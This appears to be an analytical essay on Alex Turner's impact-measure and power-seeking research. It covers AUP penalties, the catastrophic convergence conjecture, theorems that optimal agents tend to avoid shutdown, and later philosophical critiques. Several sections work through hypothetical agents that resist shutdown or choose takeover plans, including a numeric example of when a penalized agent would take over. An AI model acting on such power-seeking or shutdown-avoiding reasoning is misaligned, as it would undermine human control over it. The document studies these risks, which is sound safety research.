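Turner set out his own position in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), an illustrated sequence of fifteen LessWrong posts that began on 20 September 2019. Besides replying to the pessimists, he wanted to correct what he saw as teaching mistakes in his 2018 post introducing AUP, which he felt had not communicated its main insights well.

The sequence starts with what people mean when they call something a big deal. Turner answered that they are judging how an event changes their ability to get what they want. He imagined creatures called Pebblehoarders, who care only about pebbles. Turning all their pebbles into obsidian cubes would be a disaster for them but would matter little to anyone else. The destruction of a planet, however, would matter to nearly everyone on it, whatever their goals.

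This account explains why Filan's drifting air molecules do not feel like an impact, since their drift rarely changes, in any way a person can foresee, that person's ability to get what they want. The practical problem Krakovna raised remains, because designers who do not know what people want still have to choose some goals for the agent to protect, and randomly chosen goals may be about air molecules.

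Turner also defended the idea of a safeguard that does not depend on getting human values right. It is meant to protect people when an attempt to teach an AI their values has failed, so it should not fail for the same reason. This is a reasonable reply to Filan's suggestion that designers could teach values instead, but it assumes that an impact measure can work without relying on human values, which Filan and Krakovna both doubted.

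Turner also compared impact measures with mild optimization and corrigibility, the two subjects of his grant application. The main proposal for mild optimization was the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better actions in some trusted set instead of always taking the best one. Turner asked where the trusted set would come from, and noted that more of the available plans could be catastrophic if the agent was already powerful. Corrigibility appealed to him, but he worried that an agent might act so quickly at the start that people would lose the ability to correct it.

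#### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

On 14 February 2020, Turner published *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), which explains why AI might be dangerous by default. The conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Money, knowledge and control over other agents are useful for many different goals. When agents share a world, resources that one takes are no longer available to the others. An AI that needs what people have could therefore ruin their prospects without wishing to harm them.

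Turner called a reward function aligned if every policy that stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future does what people want. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* he allowed for exceptions to the conjecture. A goal is unaligned but harmless if its only optimal policy is to do nothing, and one that directly rewards hurting people leads to catastrophe even without power-seeking. He also limited the conjecture to whether an AI's effects are good for people, and left aside whether it is trying to do what they want.

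One commenter worried that readers would go from accepting a weak reading of the conjecture to assuming a strong one, and gave the example of people teleported to the moon. They would die from lack of oxygen, but they would not necessarily survive if given oxygen. Similarly, even if power-seeking were the usual cause of catastrophe, an agent that did not seek power could still cause one in another way. Turner's proposed remedy depends on the strong reading because it works by removing the incentive to gain power.

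#### Penalizing gains in power

For very capable agents, Turner proposed a penalty on becoming better able to achieve the agent's own goal. In simplified form, and in the notation of the AUP formula, the agent would maximize:

R(s, a) − λ × max(Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅), 0)

Here Q_R is the Q-value for the agent's own reward function, R. The penalty applies only if an action leaves the agent better able to earn R than doing nothing would. Designers no longer need random auxiliary goals, so the penalty avoids Krakovna's first problem. It also offers a way around Shah's trade-off, because an agent could do a lot of good without gaining much power for itself.

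However, this penalty no longer covers ordinary side effects. Breaking a vase does not help a robot carry boxes, so the robot receives no penalty for it. This version is therefore meant to meet Wei Dai's lower standard of preventing catastrophe, and designers would have to deal with smaller harms in some other way.

As with ordinary AUP, designers would start with a high λ and gradually lower it. Turner argued that this avoids catastrophe if catastrophic plans require, say, ten times as much power as reasonable ones. Suppose a reasonable plan yields a reward of 10 and raises the agent's power by 1, while a takeover yields 50 and raises it by 10. The agent's net reward is then 10 − λ for the reasonable plan and 50 − 10λ for the takeover. The agent would start on the reasonable plan once λ fell below 10 and switch to the takeover only if λ fell below about 4.4, which gives the designers plenty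 of room to stop in time.

The gap in power is not enough by itself, though. If the takeover earned 150 instead of 50, it would become worthwhile as soon as λ fell below 15, while the reasonable plan was still not worth doing, so the agent would carry out the takeover first. In this simple model, the reasonable plan comes first only if the takeover, which needs ten times the power, offers less than ten times the reward.

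#### How confident Turner was

At the end of the sequence, Turner gave his credences in seven claims.

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| His account describes how people feel impacted | 95% |
| The idealized form of AUP prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture is true | 85% |
| Agents trained by powerful methods on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
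| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide class of real-world tasks, for agents less capable than people | 65% |
| For superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the ability to achieve their own goal works better than penalizing gains in the ability to achieve other goals | 65% |
| A simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |

Multiplying 70% by 85% gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and the idealized proposal prevents catastrophe. Turner gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula exists, and even that estimate covered only the problem of specifying the right objective. He was thus fairly confident that he knew what an ideal impact measure should do, but much less confident that anyone could write it down. He gave the approach a 65% chance of handling ordinary side effects, clearly disagreeing with Wei Dai, who expected real-world side effects to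 defeat it.

Turner conceded more in a later comment on an interview with Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. He broadly agreed with their pessimism about using impact measures in very advanced AI. He did not think there was a good account of how the method would scale, how competing developers would all agree to use it, or how it would help ensure that a trained system had adopted the goal its designers specified. He was excited instead by "deconfusion", or getting clearer about basic concepts. He said that work on AUP kept giving him surprising results, including the SafeLife experiments, the conjecture and his early mathematics of power-seeking. He also thought he might change subject by the end of his PhD.

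Turner was conceding much of Habryka's original doubt, at least about impact measures as a practical safeguard. He defended the research on the grounds Vaniver had suggested, that it would teach people something about alignment whether or not anyone used the measures. Almost any researcher can claim to reduce confusion, but Turner's defence is fairly convincing because he could name specific results, one of which was an experiment that could have failed.

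### Whom Turner thanked

Turner spent about 700 hours over about nine months on *Reframing Impact*. He wrote that the work was made possible by CHAI, the LTFF and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk. He also thanked many people for feedback on the sequence, including Krakovna and Shah, who had both answered his question.

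*Conservative Agency* has a different list of supporters. Turner and colleagues first posted the paper on 26 February 2019, published it in the proceedings of an August 2019 workshop in Macao, and revised it in July 2019 and June 2020. In the June 2020 revision, they still credited only CHAI and BERI with supporting the work.

The most specific disclosure of Turner's funding is in the SafeLife paper, where he and his colleagues wrote that he was supported by a grant from the LTFF, paid through CEA, and had related income from a job at CHAI. His two papers on power-seeking later became chapters of his thesis. He credited the fund in the first, on optimal policies, but named no funders in the second, which extends the argument to other ways of making decisions.

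| Work | Date | Funders acknowledged for Turner's part |
|---|---|---|
| *Conservative Agency* | February 2019, revised to June 2020 | CHAI, BERI |
| *Reframing Impact* | 2019–2020 | CHAI, BERI, LTFF |
| SafeLife paper | 2020 | LTFF through CEA, with income from CHAI |
| First power-seeking paper | 2021 | BERI, LTFF, CHAI |
| Second power-seeking paper | 2022 | None |
| Doctoral thesis | May 2022 | LTFF, CEA, BERI, Oregon State University |

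Turner left CHAI out of the thesis's list of benefactors even though it had employed him, so a funder's absence from the list is weak evidence that it contributed nothing. The dates are better evidence that the fund contributed nothing to *Conservative Agency*, since Turner had designed AUP and posted the first version of the paper before the fund announced the grant.

None of the acknowledgments specifies which LTFF grant Turner meant, and the fund had recommended a second $30,000 grant by January 2020. Of these works, *Reframing Impact* is the most likely to have been supported by the 2019 grant, because most of the nine months of work on it came before the second award and it covers mild optimization and corrigibility, the subjects of the 2019 application. Either grant or both could have supported the SafeLife paper. The first power-seeking paper matches the stated purpose of the second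 grant more closely, although Turner had begun that work in the sequence.

The joint acknowledgments are good evidence that the LTFF was supporting Turner while he did this work, but they do not show how much each funder contributed or how much he would have done without the LTFF. He had applied because teaching took time away from research, so a record of the academic terms in which he did not teach would be better evidence of the grant's effect than any acknowledgment.

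## The theorems on power-seeking

Turner's work on power-seeking grew out of the gridworld result that five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects. That result suggested that many goals depend on the same abilities. If so, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to gain these abilities and avoid losing them, for example by resisting shutdown.

AI safety researchers had suspected for years that many intelligent agents would tend to seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped popularize the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, serve so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Sceptics replied that this projected human ambitions onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with proofs in *Optimal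 Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The paper began as a preprint in December 2019, with an accompanying LessWrong post. Turner published a more developed version at a machine learning conference in 2021 with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli.

### Measuring power

The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value of a state, written V*, is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state if it behaves as well as possible. Averaging this value over many reward functions R gives a rough measure of power, which Turner and colleagues corrected in two ways. They subtracted the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. They also rescaled the total so that it does not grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1:

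POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

They illustrated the measure with a small world in which an agent chooses between shutdown, a room on the left and a room on the right. Shutdown is permanent. The left room has two main states, labelled here A and B. The agent can stay in A indefinitely, but from B it must return to A on the next step. The right room has states C and D, and the agent can stay in either or move between them.

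Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. One such number averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. From shutdown, the agent earns 1/2 per step on average. From C, it can settle in the better of C and D and earn an average of 2/3 on every later step. From A, it can choose the better of A and B for the next step, but it will always be in A on the step after that, so its average reward alternates between 2/3 and 1/2. The table gives the results for a discount factor of 0.9.

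| Starting state | What the agent can do | Average optimal value | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay there | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| A (left) | Stay, or visit B every other step | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| C (right) | Settle in the better of C and D | 6.50 | 0.67 |

For shutdown, for example, the calculation is (5 − 0.5) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.5.

This ranking depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one rewards shutdown and nothing else, shutdown has the most POWER. The researchers therefore needed a result that did not depend on one convenient choice of reward functions.

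### The proof by swapping rewards

Suppose some reward function makes A more valuable than C. Now swap A's reward with C's, and B's with D's. The agent can copy on the right anything it can do on the left, so C is now worth at least as much as A was before the swap. For the same reason, A is now worth no more than C was. This gives:

new value of C ≥ old value of A > old value of C ≥ new value of A

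For example, if A and B originally gave a reward of 1 and every other state gave 0, A was worth 10 and C was worth 0. The swap reverses these values.

Every reward function that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours C, but the reverse does not hold. If B gives a reward of 1, D gives 0.9 and every other state gives 0, the agent does better from C both before and after the swap, because it can visit B only every other step.

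Turner and colleagues used this pairing to give "most reward functions" an exact meaning. They considered every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. The small world has eight states, so a reward function with eight different rewards has 40,320 arrangements. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, it is true under at least as many arrangements as the opposite claim is. This allows a tie, but the researchers also gave conditions under which the opposite claim does not hold for most reward functions. Each arrangement counts equally, however likely a designer would be to choose it.

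Turner and his coauthors proved that states with more options tend to have more POWER, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. The proof requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, a condition that is hard to meet outside small, regular worlds.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

The results cover more environments if the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited time. In that case, only the rewards where the agent ends up matter. The small world has four states in which an agent can remain indefinitely: shutdown, A, C and D. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any one of these states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. A robot can pause in the middle of a room and still end up elsewhere, but it cannot leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

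They applied the result to the video game Pac-Man by keeping its rules and replacing its score with arbitrary rewards. In their example, the player will be killed by a ghost if it goes left, while the other directions leave thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though few resemble the game's real score.

The theorem about options also suggests that most reward functions discourage an agent from immediately breaking a vase, since an agent with an intact vase can still break it later. But a reward for carrying boxes quickly can be an exception, and people write rewards of that kind. What is true of most possible reward functions may therefore not hold for the ones designers use.

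### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the value it gives to each outcome, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

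In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die to a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows how many of these six assignments make a decision rule more likely to choose fruit than the ghost.

| Decision rule | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
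| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Favour higher utilities, with some randomness | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ignore utility and choose at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth rule is a satisficer, a simple kind of mild optimizer, so the result is relevant to Turner's 2019 grant application. This satisficer never favours the ghost, and Turner and Tadepalli proved similar results for quantilizers. Settling for a good enough outcome therefore does not by itself remove the tendency to keep options open.

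The theorem assumes little about motives, as the last rule shows. An agent that chooses at random tends to survive because two of the three outcomes involve survival. "Seeking power" in this sense describes which outcomes an agent reaches, whether or not it wants power.

The 2022 paper also strengthened the earlier bound for optimal policies. The 2021 paper had shown that avoiding shutdown maximizes average reward for at least half of the arrangements of any reward function. In the small world, the researchers could swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the three other resting places, so each arrangement that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour avoiding it. This raised the fraction to at least three-quarters. In general, if the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, the fraction is at least n/(n + 1). The researchers suggested that perhaps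 only one in a million reward functions would make immediate death optimal in Pac-Man.

They also analysed a more complex example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, without training any agents. The player collects treasure from many rooms, and they considered rewards based on the items the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, while swords, torches and amulets lie elsewhere. An agent that values keys most may have no reason to leave the first room, but swapping the key's value with that of any other item gives it one. For an agent that finds the best outcome, at least three times as many arrangements of these values favour leaving as staying.

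An early deep learning system, DQN, scored zero in this game and never reached the key, so no choice of item rewards could have made it leave the room. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms would be more retargetable and that power-seeking would therefore appear as systems became more capable. This is plausible, because a useful general-purpose system has to be able to pursue many different goals. But their speculation rests on an informal argument about a game, and the three-quarters bound does not apply to trained systems.

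### Do the theorems apply to real AI?

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their 2021 theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but in most real tasks agents can't observe everything, and trained agents are rarely optimal. POWER can also overstate what a real agent can do. For example, some policy would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the person has the power to win. They sketched a version of POWER based on the best policy an agent knows.

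Seeking POWER is not always optimal, either. They constructed an environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time. POWER is an average over goals, so a state can have high POWER because it is very good for a few goals, even if another state is better for most. The theorems are therefore less trivial than they may sound, but a state's POWER alone is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

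#### From keeping options to taking control

The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to such theorems in a 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and concentrated on three of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One is that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the theorems provide. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI that would not be willing to disempower humanity to get it. An agent that wanted to save whales would also benefit from POWER. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop, but it does not explain what would make the agent dangerous.

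This objection defeats any attempt to derive catastrophe from the theorems alone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies for agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources to others' detriment, but they admitted that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower others.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires and found more limited tendencies, including biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found some tendency to preserve options but doubted that it would favour disempowering people, since disempowering them could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

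#### What counts as an option

Thorstad's second challenge replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. It does nothing there but count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same. But then the number of states an agent can reach was never a good guide to its behaviour, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

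The example shows that the results depend heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. A LessWrong commenter had raised a related problem, using a chatbot as the example. If each state is a full record of the messages, including any the chatbot sends after the customer has left, POWER can be the same in every state, yet a very capable chatbot might gain by manipulating the customer. Turner agreed that the choice of states mattered and thought the theory should reflect it, because that choice determines which reward functions a modeller can express. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but anyone applying the theorems to a real system would first have to justify a particular choice of states.

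#### Which goals will AI systems have?

The third challenge is that the theorems count reward functions equally. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of those values would make it choose another state. Thorstad compares this with a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The person is no more likely to commit a crime just because one could imagine the values of these outcomes swapped, or list many more crimes the person might commit. Training similarly favours some goals over others.

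Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to encourage power-seeking if nothing else is known about it, and that designers usually try to specify a good one but may still struggle to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how reliably training produces the intended goals, which the theorems do not address.

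Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this, partly because language models understand morality well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, OpenAI's GPT-4o said no. This is weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer and still act against it when it has something to gain. But it counts against the idea that future systems will interpret instructions as crudely as simple game-playing agents do.

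#### A partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replied to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper. Tarsney dropped the assumption that agents maximize a sum of rewards over time and considered any agent that maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. On this account, an agent is more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

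If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Gallow had warned that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is valuable is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepted that these results are elementary but pointed out that they also imply that an agent almost certain to prefer a more powerful position would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

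Real choices usually involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices for agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position because it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices.

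The problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain almost complete control, because it could then bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. Most agents would have reason to seek such power unless they already expected a very good result or would lose too much by trying. The argument would give much less reason to expect power-seeking if many AI systems shared a world that none could hope to dominate. Tarsney also left open when gaining power means taking it from others, and did not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. This defence upholds the idea that power is useful for many goals, but does not answer Thorstad's main objections.

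#### Turner's later view

A LessWrong commenter objected that training would not produce optimal policies for the specified reward function, but Turner defended studying them. He argued that researchers often use algorithms that provably converge on an optimal policy, and that anyone who thinks a proposal is unsafe at the optimum but safe in practice should be able to explain why. He later said that failing to listen to the objection was a serious error that had made his work much less impactful.

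He had also come to doubt that a trained agent's goal is simply to maximize its reward. In the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli cited his argument that reward changes a neural network during training but does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Turner still thought the theorems were informative about the goals an agent represents internally and uses to plan. Applying them this way requires evidence about which goals training tends to produce, and counting every possible goal equally cannot provide that evidence.
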